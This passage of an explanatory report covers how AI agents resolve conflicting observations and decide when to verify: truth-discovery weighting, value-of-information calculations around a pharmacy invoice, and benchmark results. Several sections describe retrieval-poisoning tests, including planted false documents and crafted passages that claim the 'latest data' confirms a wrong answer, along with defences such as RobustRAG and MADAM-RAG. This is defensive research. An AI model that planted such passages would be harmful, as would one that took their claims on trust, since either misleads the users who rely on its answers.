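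When they recalculated the answers to 60 numerical tasks in the benchmark, they found seven wrong values in their own answer key and two ties that it had overlooked. They also removed two other questions that asked for a conversion rate without saying whether to divide by clicks or by views, because the choice changed the answer. A separate calculation can miss this kind of problem, since two separately written tools could easily choose the same denominator and agree on an answer that the user did not want.

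Before relying on a cross-check, an agent can list what the two calls have in common.

| What both calls share | Error that could appear in both | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's input | A mistyped batch number | Reading the number from the box again |
| The meaning given to the question | Revenue that includes sales tax | Asking the user which figure they want |
| A software library | Dates with day and month reversed | Looking at the original text of a few dates |
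| The source table | Sales entered under the wrong store | Bank deposits or till receipts |

An agent can often fill in such a list from the tools' documentation and its own earlier calls.

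## What should an agent do when its observations disagree?

When two observations disagree, at least one of them is wrong, out of date or about something else. Before choosing between them, an agent should check that both describe the same thing, because two correct observations can appear to conflict.

### Two figures can both be right

Some web pages give the height of Mount Everest as 29,029 feet and others as 8,848 metres. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* uses this example to show why a program should convert values to one format before comparing them, since the two heights agree once they are in the same unit.

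Sources sometimes disagree because they date from different years. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a search for the recommended intake of vitamin D that returns 400 international units from a 2010 guideline and 600 to 800 from a 2020 one. Each page may report its guideline accurately, but someone who wants current advice needs the later figure.

Observations may also disagree because they concern different people or things. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. The agent should report both years and explain whose they are. A third document that gives 1998 for the basketball player is wrong. Differing definitions cause similar confusion, for instance when one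 revenue figure includes sales tax and another doesn't.

The conflict in the Glenmark recall survives this check, because the notice and the boxes both give an expiry date for the same batch.

### Counting votes and weighting them

A majority vote treats all sources as equally reliable and independent. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* reports that Google's top results for Everest's height included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The first figure appeared most often and would have won a vote, although the survey treats the third as correct. (In 2020 China and Nepal announced a new height of 8,848.86 metres, or about 29,032 feet, so all three are now out of date.)

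If an agent knows how accurate its sources are, it can give the better ones more weight. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to answer yes when yes is correct as when no is correct. For independent sources, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add, so each source's answer gets a log-odds weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be right.

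| Accuracy of the source | Weight of its vote |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

Suppose one source that is right 95% of the time reports a recall, and two that are each right 70% of the time report none. The vote for a recall has a log-odds weight of 2.94 and the two votes against it have a combined weight of 1.69, which makes a recall 78% likely. At least four of the weaker sources would have to agree to outvote the stronger one.

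The result changes if the question is about a date. With n equally likely wrong values, each source's weight becomes ln(np/(1 − p)), which *Truth Discovery Algorithms* gives for a method called Accu. If there are nine possible wrong dates, two 70% sources that agree outweigh one 95% source by 2.6 to 1, because two mistaken sources would rarely pick the same wrong date by chance.

Both versions depend on accurate estimates of p. If the 95% source is really right only 80% of the time, the two weaker sources should win the yes-or-no vote as well. A single figure for each source can also mislead. For example, a regulator may be almost perfectly reliable about which batches it has recalled but less reliable about expiry dates that companies supply.

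### Estimating accuracy without known answers

An agent rarely knows how accurate its sources are, but truth-discovery algorithms estimate this from the disagreements between them. Like Dong and colleagues' program, these algorithms alternate between choosing values and scoring sources, but most don't check whether sources copied from each other. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* illustrates the idea with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. The wrong answers are in bold.

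| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | **Maryland** |
| Abraham Lincoln | **Illinois** | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | **Delhi** | Porbandar | **Mumbai** |
| John Kennedy | **Texas** | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | **Kenya** | Hawaii | **Kenya** |
| Franklin Roosevelt | **Georgia** | New York | New York |

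A majority vote gives the wrong birthplace for Obama and produces no winner for Gandhi. On the five politicians other than Gandhi, Source 1 matches the majority twice, and Sources 2 and 3 match it four times each. If the algorithm treats these rates as accuracies of 40%, 80% and 80%, the yes-or-no weights are −0.41, 1.39 and 1.39. Hawaii, backed by Source 2, then scores 1.39, while Kenya, backed by Sources 1 and 3, scores 0.98. In the next round, Source 2 matches all five chosen answers and Source 3 matches only three, so the algorithm also uses Source 2's answer for Gandhi, and all six answers are right.

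This success is fragile. A birthplace has many possible wrong values, so the formula with n should suit the question better. But if n is 2, Source 1's weight rises to 0.29 and Kenya wins by 2.37 to 2.08. Sources 2 and 3 still look equally accurate, so the algorithm settles on Kenya and never resolves Gandhi's birthplace. The formula fails here because it assumes that sources are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer, and Kenya was a widespread false rumour.

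Any majority that shares an error can make the algorithm settle on it in this way, as websites A and B did in the five-batch example. On yes-or-no questions, the algorithm can't detect the mistake from the answers alone. Swapping yes and no throughout the list of true answers, and changing every accuracy p to 1 − p, would leave the sources' answers exactly as likely as before. The algorithm therefore has to assume from the start that most sources are usually right.

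*Truth Discovery Algorithms* compared 12 of these methods on 9,120 artificial data sets with known answers. Nearly all the methods were close to perfect when 80% of sources always gave true values, but most did worse than random guessing when 80% always gave false values and there were few different values to choose from.

The comparison also used five real data sets. The table shows precision (the share of values marked as true that were actually true) for four of them. It omits the fifth, the bookstore listings, which the researchers had also used to tune the methods.

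| Data | Majority vote | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Flight times and gates | 82.1% | 91.1% (Accu) |
| Weather | 63.1% | 64.4% (TruthFinder) |
| City populations | 82.1% | 85.4% (AccuNoDep) |
| Biographies | 70.7% | 70.9% (2-Estimates) |

The best method on each of the five sets gained an average of 3.2 percentage points. Even this overstates the benefit, because a different method won on each set and a user without the answers couldn't have known which to choose. On the flight data, Accu also discounted votes that looked copied. AccuNoDep, which skips this step, scored 79%, below a plain majority vote.

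Like copy detection, these methods need sources that overlap on many facts, so they are of little use to a search agent with three pages about one batch of tablets.

### When the right answer is spread over several records

A search agent can instead prefer the primary source, however many other pages contradict it. This works if that source established the fact in question, but the regulator's notice did not establish the expiry date. It also takes effort, because the primary evidence may be spread over several records while a secondary page states a wrong answer outright.

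*DRNOISE* tests this situation with 100 invented tasks. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent has to combine the supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery records to find that it was Brindle Components. A second chain of records, from accounts and gate logs, leads to the same answer, but no single record states it. Each agent attempts every task twice, once with the relevant records mixed in with many unrelated documents, and once with an added document that states a wrong answer. In the supplier task, the added document is a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication.

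The figures below are averages over three runs. The last column covers only tasks that the model had answered correctly without the false document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
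| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four capable models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points because of one document. GPT-5.4 also lost 48 points in a different agent framework, MiroFlow.

With the false document present, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1. It found at least one truthful record in every task but a complete chain in only 16 of the 100 tasks, down from 45. Further tests on GPT-5.4, each run once, show what helped.

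| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The false document and ordinary instructions | 12 |
| A general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Instructions that distinguish summaries from underlying records | 64 and 67 (two versions) |
| A report stating the right answer, in place of one chain | 63 |
| All the records at once, with the false document | 91 |
| All the records at once, without it | 100 |

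The model could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the records, so most of its errors came from stopping too early. In the EchoSpec experiment, agents also stopped once a passage stated an answer. But in two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after receiving records that refuted it.

The successful instructions in effect tell the agent to prefer primary sources. However, the researchers knew what the trap was when they wrote them, and every misleading summary in the benchmark was false. Many real summaries are correct, and the tests don't measure how much extra searching the instructions would cause for those.

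An agent also can't rely on how official a document looks. GPT-5.4 switched to the false claim on 54% of the tasks it had previously solved when the claim appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post. The rate was 84% for the trade-press review and 83% for an official-looking audit report.

### Answering from each document separately

If a model reads all its documents together, one document can affect how the model treats the others, for example by calling them outdated. Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed RobustRAG to prevent this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). The model answers separately from each passage or small group of passages, and may reply "I don't know". A program then combines the answers.

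On a multiple-choice question, an agent can let each retrieved passage vote for an answer and choose the answer with the most votes. Suppose a search returns ten passages, and an attacker has planted one of them. If six of the genuine passages vote for one answer and three for the runner-up, the planted passage can raise the runner-up only to four votes, so it can't change the result. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

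Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody had tampered with the passages, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could also guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system had no guarantee. These results come from models now several generations old, though the voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

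The guarantee holds only if useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones, so eight passages repeating a false claim would still outvote one genuine passage. Reading passages one at a time also works only for questions that a single passage can answer. In the supplier task, no genuine record is enough on its own, so a model reading each one separately would have to reply "I don't know", and the only answer left to count would be the one from the false review.

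MADAM-RAG, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a debate between instances of a model, called readers here, that each read one document and propose an answer. Another instance, the aggregator, summarises the proposals and gives its reasons, and the readers may then revise their answers. The debate ends when no answer changes or after three rounds. Because each document has its own reader to defend it, an unusual but valid answer such as the professor's birth year can be kept even if most pages are about the basketball player. The method assumes that a reader with a false document will be unable to defend it.

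With Llama 3.3 70B, the debate scored 43.1% on a test of misinformation, compared with 27.3% when the model read all the documents together. On Wang and colleagues' own test, which mixes misinformation, ambiguous questions and irrelevant pages, the debate scored 34.4% and reading everything together scored 32.6%. All the methods did worse as the researchers added more false documents.

Later tests have been less favourable. MADAM-RAG declined to answer most questions in the EchoSpec experiment, even without echoes. In the single-author preprint *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and compared it with three other systems on 921 factual questions. Korn added one false passage per question, which either simply stated a wrong answer or was crafted to claim that many outdated sources gave the true answer and that the latest data confirmed the wrong one.

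| System | Correct without a false passage | Fooled by a plain one | Fooled by a crafted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads ten passages together | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Model that searches a large collection with code | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The last two columns cover questions that the system had previously answered correctly and for which it retrieved the false passage. The agent did about as well as MADAM-RAG against crafted passages and much better against plain ones, without losing accuracy on clean documents. The system in the last row was misled least often, but it had about 2,600 passages instead of ten, so the false one may have had less influence.

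Korn's version of MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when all the passages were genuine. Korn warns that this may partly reflect differences from the original, such as using a different model and showing readers each other's full replies instead of a summary.

The crafted passages exploit the sensible rule that newer information should replace older information. An agent that resolves a conflict by date should therefore check when each source appeared rather than accept a passage's own claim to be the latest.

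### Reporting the conflict

If no rule settles the conflict, the agent can report it or decline to answer. Korn ranks a response that presents both answers above one that gives none, because the reader at least sees the correct answer with a warning. But Korn accepts that the order could reverse in high-stakes settings, where somebody might act on either answer.

Systems seldom gave the best response, which is to answer correctly and mention the conflict. With crafted passages, a language-model judge put 7.5% to 21.6% of responses in this category, depending on the system. The true rates are probably about half that, because in a comparison with human labels, only 48.5% of the responses the judge put in this category belonged there.

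A useful report includes each value, its source, how the agent tried to resolve the difference and what would settle it. Before the correction in the Glenmark case, the agent could report both dates and note that the reposts only copy the notice. The batch number matches, so the agent could recommend setting the boxes aside while somebody asks Glenmark which date is right.

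## When is another check worth its cost?

Another check is worth making if it lowers the expected loss from a wrong decision by more than the value of the resources it uses. Whether it does depends on how often the first observation is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how well the check tells right observations from wrong ones.

### What a check costs

The fee for a call is only one of the costs.

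| Cost | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Money | The service charges for each query |
| Tokens | The model has to read the result, which then stays in its context |
| Delay | In ToxicBench, two attempts took about twice as long as one |
| Rate limits | A check now may use up a call that the agent needs later |
| Side effects | Phoning a wholesaler interrupts somebody |
| Longer context | A wrong or irrelevant result can mislead later steps, a risk that grows as an agent searches for longer |

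The cost of a check varies widely. *Sherlock* (2025), a paper on multi-step agent workflows, found that verifying a single output could multiply the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for checking citations, rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per citation, and language models cost about a hundred times more. Agents that could make up to five tool calls per citation cost two to five times as much as a single model call, without a matching gain. An agent should therefore choose the cheapest check that could expose the suspected error.

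### The value of a check

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning something before deciding. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). To calculate it, the agent finds the expected loss of its best choice without the check. It then finds the expected loss of its best choice after each possible result, averages those losses, and subtracts the average from the loss without the check. The agent should check if the difference is larger than the cost of the check.

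Suppose a pharmacy's agent must decide whether to pay a wholesaler's invoice. The stock record shows that the delivery arrived in full, and such records are right 85% of the time. If the agent pays for boxes that never came, recovering the money costs £100. The agent can also ask the pharmacist to count the boxes, which costs £20 of her time and always shows whether they all arrived.

Paying at once has an expected loss of 0.15 × £100, or £15. Asking costs £20, so without a check the agent should pay.

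The agent can pay £2 to look up the courier's delivery log, which comes from a separate scan of the boxes. The log agrees with the stock record 90% of the time when the record is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong.

| | Log agrees | Log disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Record is right | 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5% | 0.85 × 0.1 = 8.5% |
| Record is wrong | 0.15 × 0.2 = 3.0% | 0.15 × 0.8 = 12.0% |
| Chance of this result | 79.5% | 20.5% |
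| Chance that the record is wrong, given this result | 3.0 ÷ 79.5 = 3.8% | 12.0 ÷ 20.5 = 58.5% |
| Expected loss from paying | £3.77 | £58.54 |
| Cost of asking | £20 | £20 |
| Better choice | Pay | Ask |

The expected total is £9.10: the £2 fee, £3.00 (0.795 × £3.77) for the cases where the log agrees, and £4.10 (0.205 × £20) for those where it disagrees. Paying at once costs £15. The information is therefore worth £7.90 before the fee, and the agent is £5.90 better off after it.

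Now suppose the £2 buys a look at the pharmacy's dashboard, which takes its figures from the same stock record. The dashboard agrees with the record 90% of the time whether or not the record is right, because only display glitches make the two differ. The two agree and are right in 76.5% of all cases and agree but are wrong in 13.5%, so the chance of an error after agreement is 13.5 ÷ 90, or 15%. The chance after a disagreement is 1.5 ÷ 10, also 15%. The agent should pay in both cases, so the information has no value, and the expected total is £15 plus the £2 fee, or £17.

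An agent that mistook the dashboard for a separate source would do slightly worse still. It would ask the pharmacist whenever the dashboard disagreed, so its expected total cost would be £2 + (0.9 × £15) + (0.1 × £20) = £17.50.

### A check that cannot change the decision

The courier's log is informative, but it would be worth nothing to an agent that was going to pay regardless. That agent would lose £3.77 on average when the log agreed and £58.54 when it disagreed. Weighted by how often each happens, these losses are £3 and £12, which add up to the same £15 as before. The log is valuable only because the agent asks the pharmacist instead of paying in the 20.5% of cases where the log disagrees, which saves £38.54 on average.

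Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check that leaves the world unchanged does not, on average, lower the expected loss of an action the agent has already settled on. A program that scored checks by how much they reduced the risk of a fixed action would therefore never rate one as worth running.

The agent can use this to rule out many checks in advance by asking what it would do after each possible result. In the table, the costs and the courier's log stay as they were, and only how often the stock record is wrong changes.

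| Chance that the record is wrong | Effect of looking at the log | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.0% | None: the agent should pay even if the log disagrees | Pay |
| 3.0% to 6.1% | May change the decision, but saves less than £2 | Pay |
| 6.1% to 47.1% | Saves more than £2 | Check |
| 47.1% to 52.9% | May change the decision, but saves less than £2 | Ask |
| Above 52.9% | None: the agent should ask even if the log agrees | Ask |

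The stakes matter as much as the error rate. If the record is wrong 15% of the time, the agent should pay at once when a mistake would cost less than about £51, check the log between £51 and £463, and go straight to the pharmacist above that. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. It can send printed leaflets there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They show that an action can pass through the same three stages as its stakes rise. If the check is imperfect, there is always a level of stakes above which even a favourable result would not justify acting.

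### Several checks in a row

A check that is worthless by itself can be useful as the first of two. If the courier's log disagrees with the stock record, the chance of an error is 58.5%. If a second check of the same quality, with its own origin, then supported the stock record, the chance would fall to 23.9%. Paying would still have an expected loss of £23.88, so the agent would ask the pharmacist whatever the second check showed.

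A third check gives the agent a better plan. If the second check disagrees with the record (51.0% of the time), the agent asks, at a cost of £20. If it agrees (49.0%), the agent makes the third check and pays only if that agrees too. The expected loss from that point is £12.12, including the third check's fee. The whole plan costs £2 + (0.510 × £20) + (0.490 × £12.12), or £18.14, a little less than the £20 cost of asking straight away.

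Wang and colleagues built this kind of planning into AMV-Guard, a program that decides before each action whether the agent should check something, act or decline. It first looks for a single check worth making, and if it finds none, it considers pairs of checks. In a development test, considering pairs raised the share of safe actions approved from 17% to 100%, and the program still approved no harmful ones. The average cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units.

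Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave a general method for deciding when to stop testing. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Wald developed it for quality control, where an inspector can look at the evidence after each item instead of fixing the sample size beforehand. After each observation, the tester multiplies together all the likelihood ratios so far. If the product rises above an upper threshold, the tester accepts the claim, and if it falls below a lower one, the tester rejects it. Otherwise, the test continues.

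If the tester will tolerate a chance α of accepting a false claim and a chance β of rejecting a true one, the thresholds are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With both chances at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

The earlier recall question has even starting odds and independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. A lead of two for either answer gives odds of only 16 to 1, so the agent continues until one answer leads by three, at 64 to 1. It consults 4.8 sources on average and is wrong 1.5% of the time. A majority vote with a fixed number of sources would need eleven to do as well, because the sequential test uses few calls on easy cases.

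These figures hold only if the sources are independent. If every later source copies the first, the agent always stops at the earliest possible point, after three sources, and is right 80% of the time instead of the 98.5% it calculates.

Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose each later source copies the first in half of all cases, as in the earlier example. An agent that treats all the sources as independent stops after 4.3 sources on average and is wrong 17.6% of the time. If the first three sources all report a recall, it calculates odds of 64 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1. An agent that allows for the copying needs five agreeing reports in a row to pass the threshold of 19 to 1.

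*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same two-threshold test to decide when to stop querying language models. Its analysis assumes that the average evidence added by a model's answer does not depend on how much evidence has already accumulated. That would be a poor assumption for repeated calls about one document, since Bara found that their reading errors were strongly correlated.

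### How models decide what to verify

Many models buy checks they don't need when given explicit costs and probabilities. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 invented scenarios about working with an unreliable partner. Chu and Huang specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each of three stages.

In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two contributors before deciding whether to replace one. Testing was worth the fee in 42 of these scenarios. In the other 32, the models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the later choices. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

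Some models also skipped tests when testing was worthwhile. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 8 of the 42 such scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the right choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a current model can do this task when it is given the numbers.

In a smaller experiment, Chu and Huang also gave the models exact, updated probabilities for how reliable the partner was. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. The models still made bad decisions with correct estimates, so poor estimates can't be the only reason for them.

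This excess of checking seems to contradict ToxicBench, where data agents usually accepted a wrong total without checking it. One likely reason for the difference is that Chu and Huang listed the test among the available actions, while the data agents had to think of checking themselves. Sonnet's behaviour fits this explanation. In seven scenarios, it bought a worthwhile audit every time. In seven matching scenarios, it could have learned about its partners by dividing the work differently, but it chose the cheapest immediate option every time.

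Wang and colleagues have AMV-Guard do the calculation instead of the model. They tested AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages, after changing some of the facts the agent had stored. The figures for harmful actions exclude cases where the agent had misunderstood the request or planned the wrong action from the start.

| Method | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
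|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| AMV-Guard without adaptive choice of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard chooses each check based on earlier results, which cut the cost by 34% compared with the non-adaptive version. Its safety came partly from acting less often, as it approved an action in 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the method that checked everything. When the researchers kept the action and the evidence the same and varied only the loss from a mistake, AMV-Guard checked in 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases.

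The results were weaker on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. A simpler version of AMV-Guard reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9%, but task success also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Under the rule, whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful actions would do.

### How models decide whether to call a tool at all

Four other studies from 2026 examine the earlier decision of whether to call or offer a tool at all. In most of their tasks the agent has no observation to verify yet, so they measure whether models recognise a useful call rather than a useful check.

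*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to call a tool into three parts. Need is whether the model would do poorly without the tool. Utility is how much the tool raises or lowers the model's score. Affordability is whether the gain justifies the cost or, when the budget allows only a few calls, whether this call should be one of them. For a check, the corresponding questions are how likely the observation is to be wrong, how much the check would improve the decision, and what the check costs.

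They tested seven models on three web-search tasks and three arithmetic tasks with a calculator. Each model answered without the tool, with the tool every time, and with the choice of whether to use it. The table gives factual-accuracy scores for four of the models on 500 requests to describe a person or thing. The figures in brackets are the share of requests on which the model searched.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
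|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the requests and gained nothing on average, although well-chosen searches could have raised its score to 0.94. The last column is an upper limit because it shows the better of the two versions' results, chosen after both were known.

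Redundant searches could also do harm. GPT-OSS-120B scored highly without searching on 150 of the 500 requests, and with a search its answers got worse on 32% of those. On the other 350, searching improved 44% of the answers. Some of the harm may be an artefact of scoring, because a language model judged the answers. If its scores are partly random, requests selected for high scores will tend to score lower the second time.

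*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents When2Tool, a benchmark that varies how much a model needs a tool. Its 18 environments range from sums a model can do unaided to arithmetic with trillions, and from famous facts to invented ones that no model could know. By default, the models called tools even on the easy tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

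Telling six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls by an average of 0.46 per task, but lowered average accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. It also reduced calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them. Asking a model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting lowered accuracy even more in some cases. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, which often wrote that it would use a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

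Sun and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's hidden state, meaning its internal numbers after it has processed the question but before it writes anything. The probe predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. They used the prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This cut tool calls by 0.48 per task, or 38%, and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

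Wu and colleagues also found that hidden states could predict need, often better than the model's own statements. They had little success predicting utility, which depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. An agent choosing a cross-check has the same difficulty. Its hidden state may hold some information about whether it already knows an answer, but the quality of an outside source doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

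Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, studied agents that answer questions about images and can call tools to read text, find objects or estimate depth. These calls come closer to cross-checks, because the agent has already seen the image and a tool can contradict its first impression. The researchers asked a Qwen3-VL model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The answer changed from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, it remained right or remained wrong. (Some of those calls may have helped at a later step.)

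ToolGate is a small classifier that reads the agent's text so far and decides whether to run each proposed tool call. It reduced token use to between 64% and 69% of the original. On types of question it had not been trained on, average accuracy hardly changed, from 70.8% to 71.2% with one model and from 75.2% to 75.3% with a larger one. When the researchers instead asked the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile, accuracy fell to 60.0% and the number of calls more than doubled. This result, like that of the hidden-state probe, suggests that developers may do better to put the decision in a separate program than in the prompt.

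*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers how many tools to give an agent before it starts. Its rule adds the next tool if the expected gain divided by the cost is at least λ, the weight given to each unit of cost. Suppose λ is 0.1, one tool adds 0.6 to the expected value of the task at a cost of 10, and another adds 0.4 at a cost of 2. The rule includes the second tool, which gains 0.2 per unit of cost, and rejects the first, which gains 0.06. A program that ranked the tools by expected gain alone would choose the first.

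Feng and colleagues trained a program to decide where to stop in a ranked list of tools and tested it on 1,343 tasks. On 67 retail tasks, its average payoff (1 if the agent received every tool it needed, minus the same penalty for each tool provided) was 0.40. Giving every task the same number of tools scored 0.28, and the best possible cut-off for each task scored 0.51. In live runs, agents received an average of 4.4 of the seven information tools and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when they had all seven, a difference that could be due to chance. The program makes its choice before any tool runs, so it can't request a second check in response to disagreement from the first. The researchers leave that to future work.

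### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on how often the agent's observation is wrong and how often the check would repeat the same error, but an agent rarely knows either rate. Neither study of verification tests whether an agent can estimate the second rate. Chu and Huang supplied the probabilities, and Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the reliability of each check.

They did test estimates of the error rate. The confidence attached to the agent's stored facts differed from the actual frequency of errors by an average of 32 percentage points. Calibrating it on earlier cases with known answers reduced this gap to 8 points. In the pharmacy example, an agent that estimated the error rate at 7% instead of 15% would still check the log, because any estimate between 6.1% and 47.1% leads to that choice. An agent that estimated it at 5% would pay at once, which raises the expected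 loss from £9.10 to £15.

Misjudging independence is more dangerous when the stakes are high. The table compares the courier's log with the dashboard, for an agent that treats both as separate sources. The last column gives the share of the stock record's errors that a check could repeat before the agent would do better without the check, assuming the check still agrees with the record 90% of the time when the record is right.

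| Cost of a wrong payment | Best choice without a check | Expected loss with the courier's log | Expected loss with the dashboard | Errors a check can repeat and still be worth £2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | Pay: £15 | £9.10 | £17.50 | 69% |
| £200 | Ask: £20 | £12.10 | £31.00 | 49% |
| £400 | Ask: £20 | £18.10 | £58.00 | 23% |

At £100, the agent would have paid anyway, so its mistake about the dashboard costs only £2.50. At £400, it would have asked the pharmacist, but the dashboard's agreement leads it to pay instead, and its expected loss nearly triples. The margin for error also shrinks at £400. The courier's log repeats 20% of the record's errors, and checking it would stop being worthwhile if it repeated 23%.

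The pharmacy could estimate that share from past deliveries by having somebody count the boxes and noting how often the log repeated a wrong stock record. Only wrong records help with this estimate, so if 15% are wrong, the pharmacy would need about 133 deliveries to find 20 errors. If the log repeated four of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 8% to 42%. That is enough to justify the check when a mistake costs £100 or £200. At £400, using the log instead of asking the pharmacist could save about £9 per delivery or lose about £10, so the pharmacy should collect more data or keep asking.

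Past figures also stop applying if the source changes. If the courier began filling in its log from the pharmacy's stock record, the log would repeat nearly every error in that record, and the agent would see only that the two agreed more often.

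## How diverse and well supported are the sources in deep research reports?

Deep research agents usually cite pages that load and are on topic, but in recent tests those pages often didn't support the claims they were cited for. There is less evidence on source diversity. Researchers have mostly compared which pages or websites the reports cite, which doesn't show how many original sources the claims come from.

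### One claim, three citations

Suppose a report written in November 2024 states that batch 17231510A of the recalled vitamin B12 tablets expires on 30 November 2024. The report cites Numark's repost, the letter to Scotland's health service, and Community Pharmacy England's repost, which by then included the correction to 31 December.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working links | Cited pages that open | 3 of 3 |
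| Relevance | Cited pages on the same topic as the claim | 3 of 3 |
| Claim support, by citation (precision) | Citations whose page states or entails the claim | 2 of 3 |
| Claim support, by claim (recall) | Claims that their citations support | 1 of 1 |
| Supported citations | Citations that pass the support test | 2 |
| Diversity by domain | Different websites | 3 |
| Diversity by publisher type | Pharmacy organisations and government | 2 |
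| Diversity by origin | Origins behind the supporting pages | 1 |

None of these measures would reveal that the claim is false. Claim support compares a report with the pages it cites, so a mistake copied accurately from a cited page passes. The only citation that would lead a reader to the correct date is the one that fails the support test.

Counting domains can also understate the number of origins. If a report cites ten separate clinical trials through PubMed, an index of medical papers, the citations share one domain but have ten origins.

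### How DeepResearch Bench checks citations

An early attempt to measure claim support in these reports came from Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*. Experts wrote 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. The benchmark checks the citations in each agent's report in four steps:

1. A language model lists each statement in the report with the web address it cites.
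2. If several statements cite the same address for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one.
3. A program downloads the text of each page, and the model judges whether it supports the statement.
4. The program calculates citation accuracy, the share of these pairs that pass, and the average number of supported citations per report.

| Agent, first half of 2025 | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
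|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
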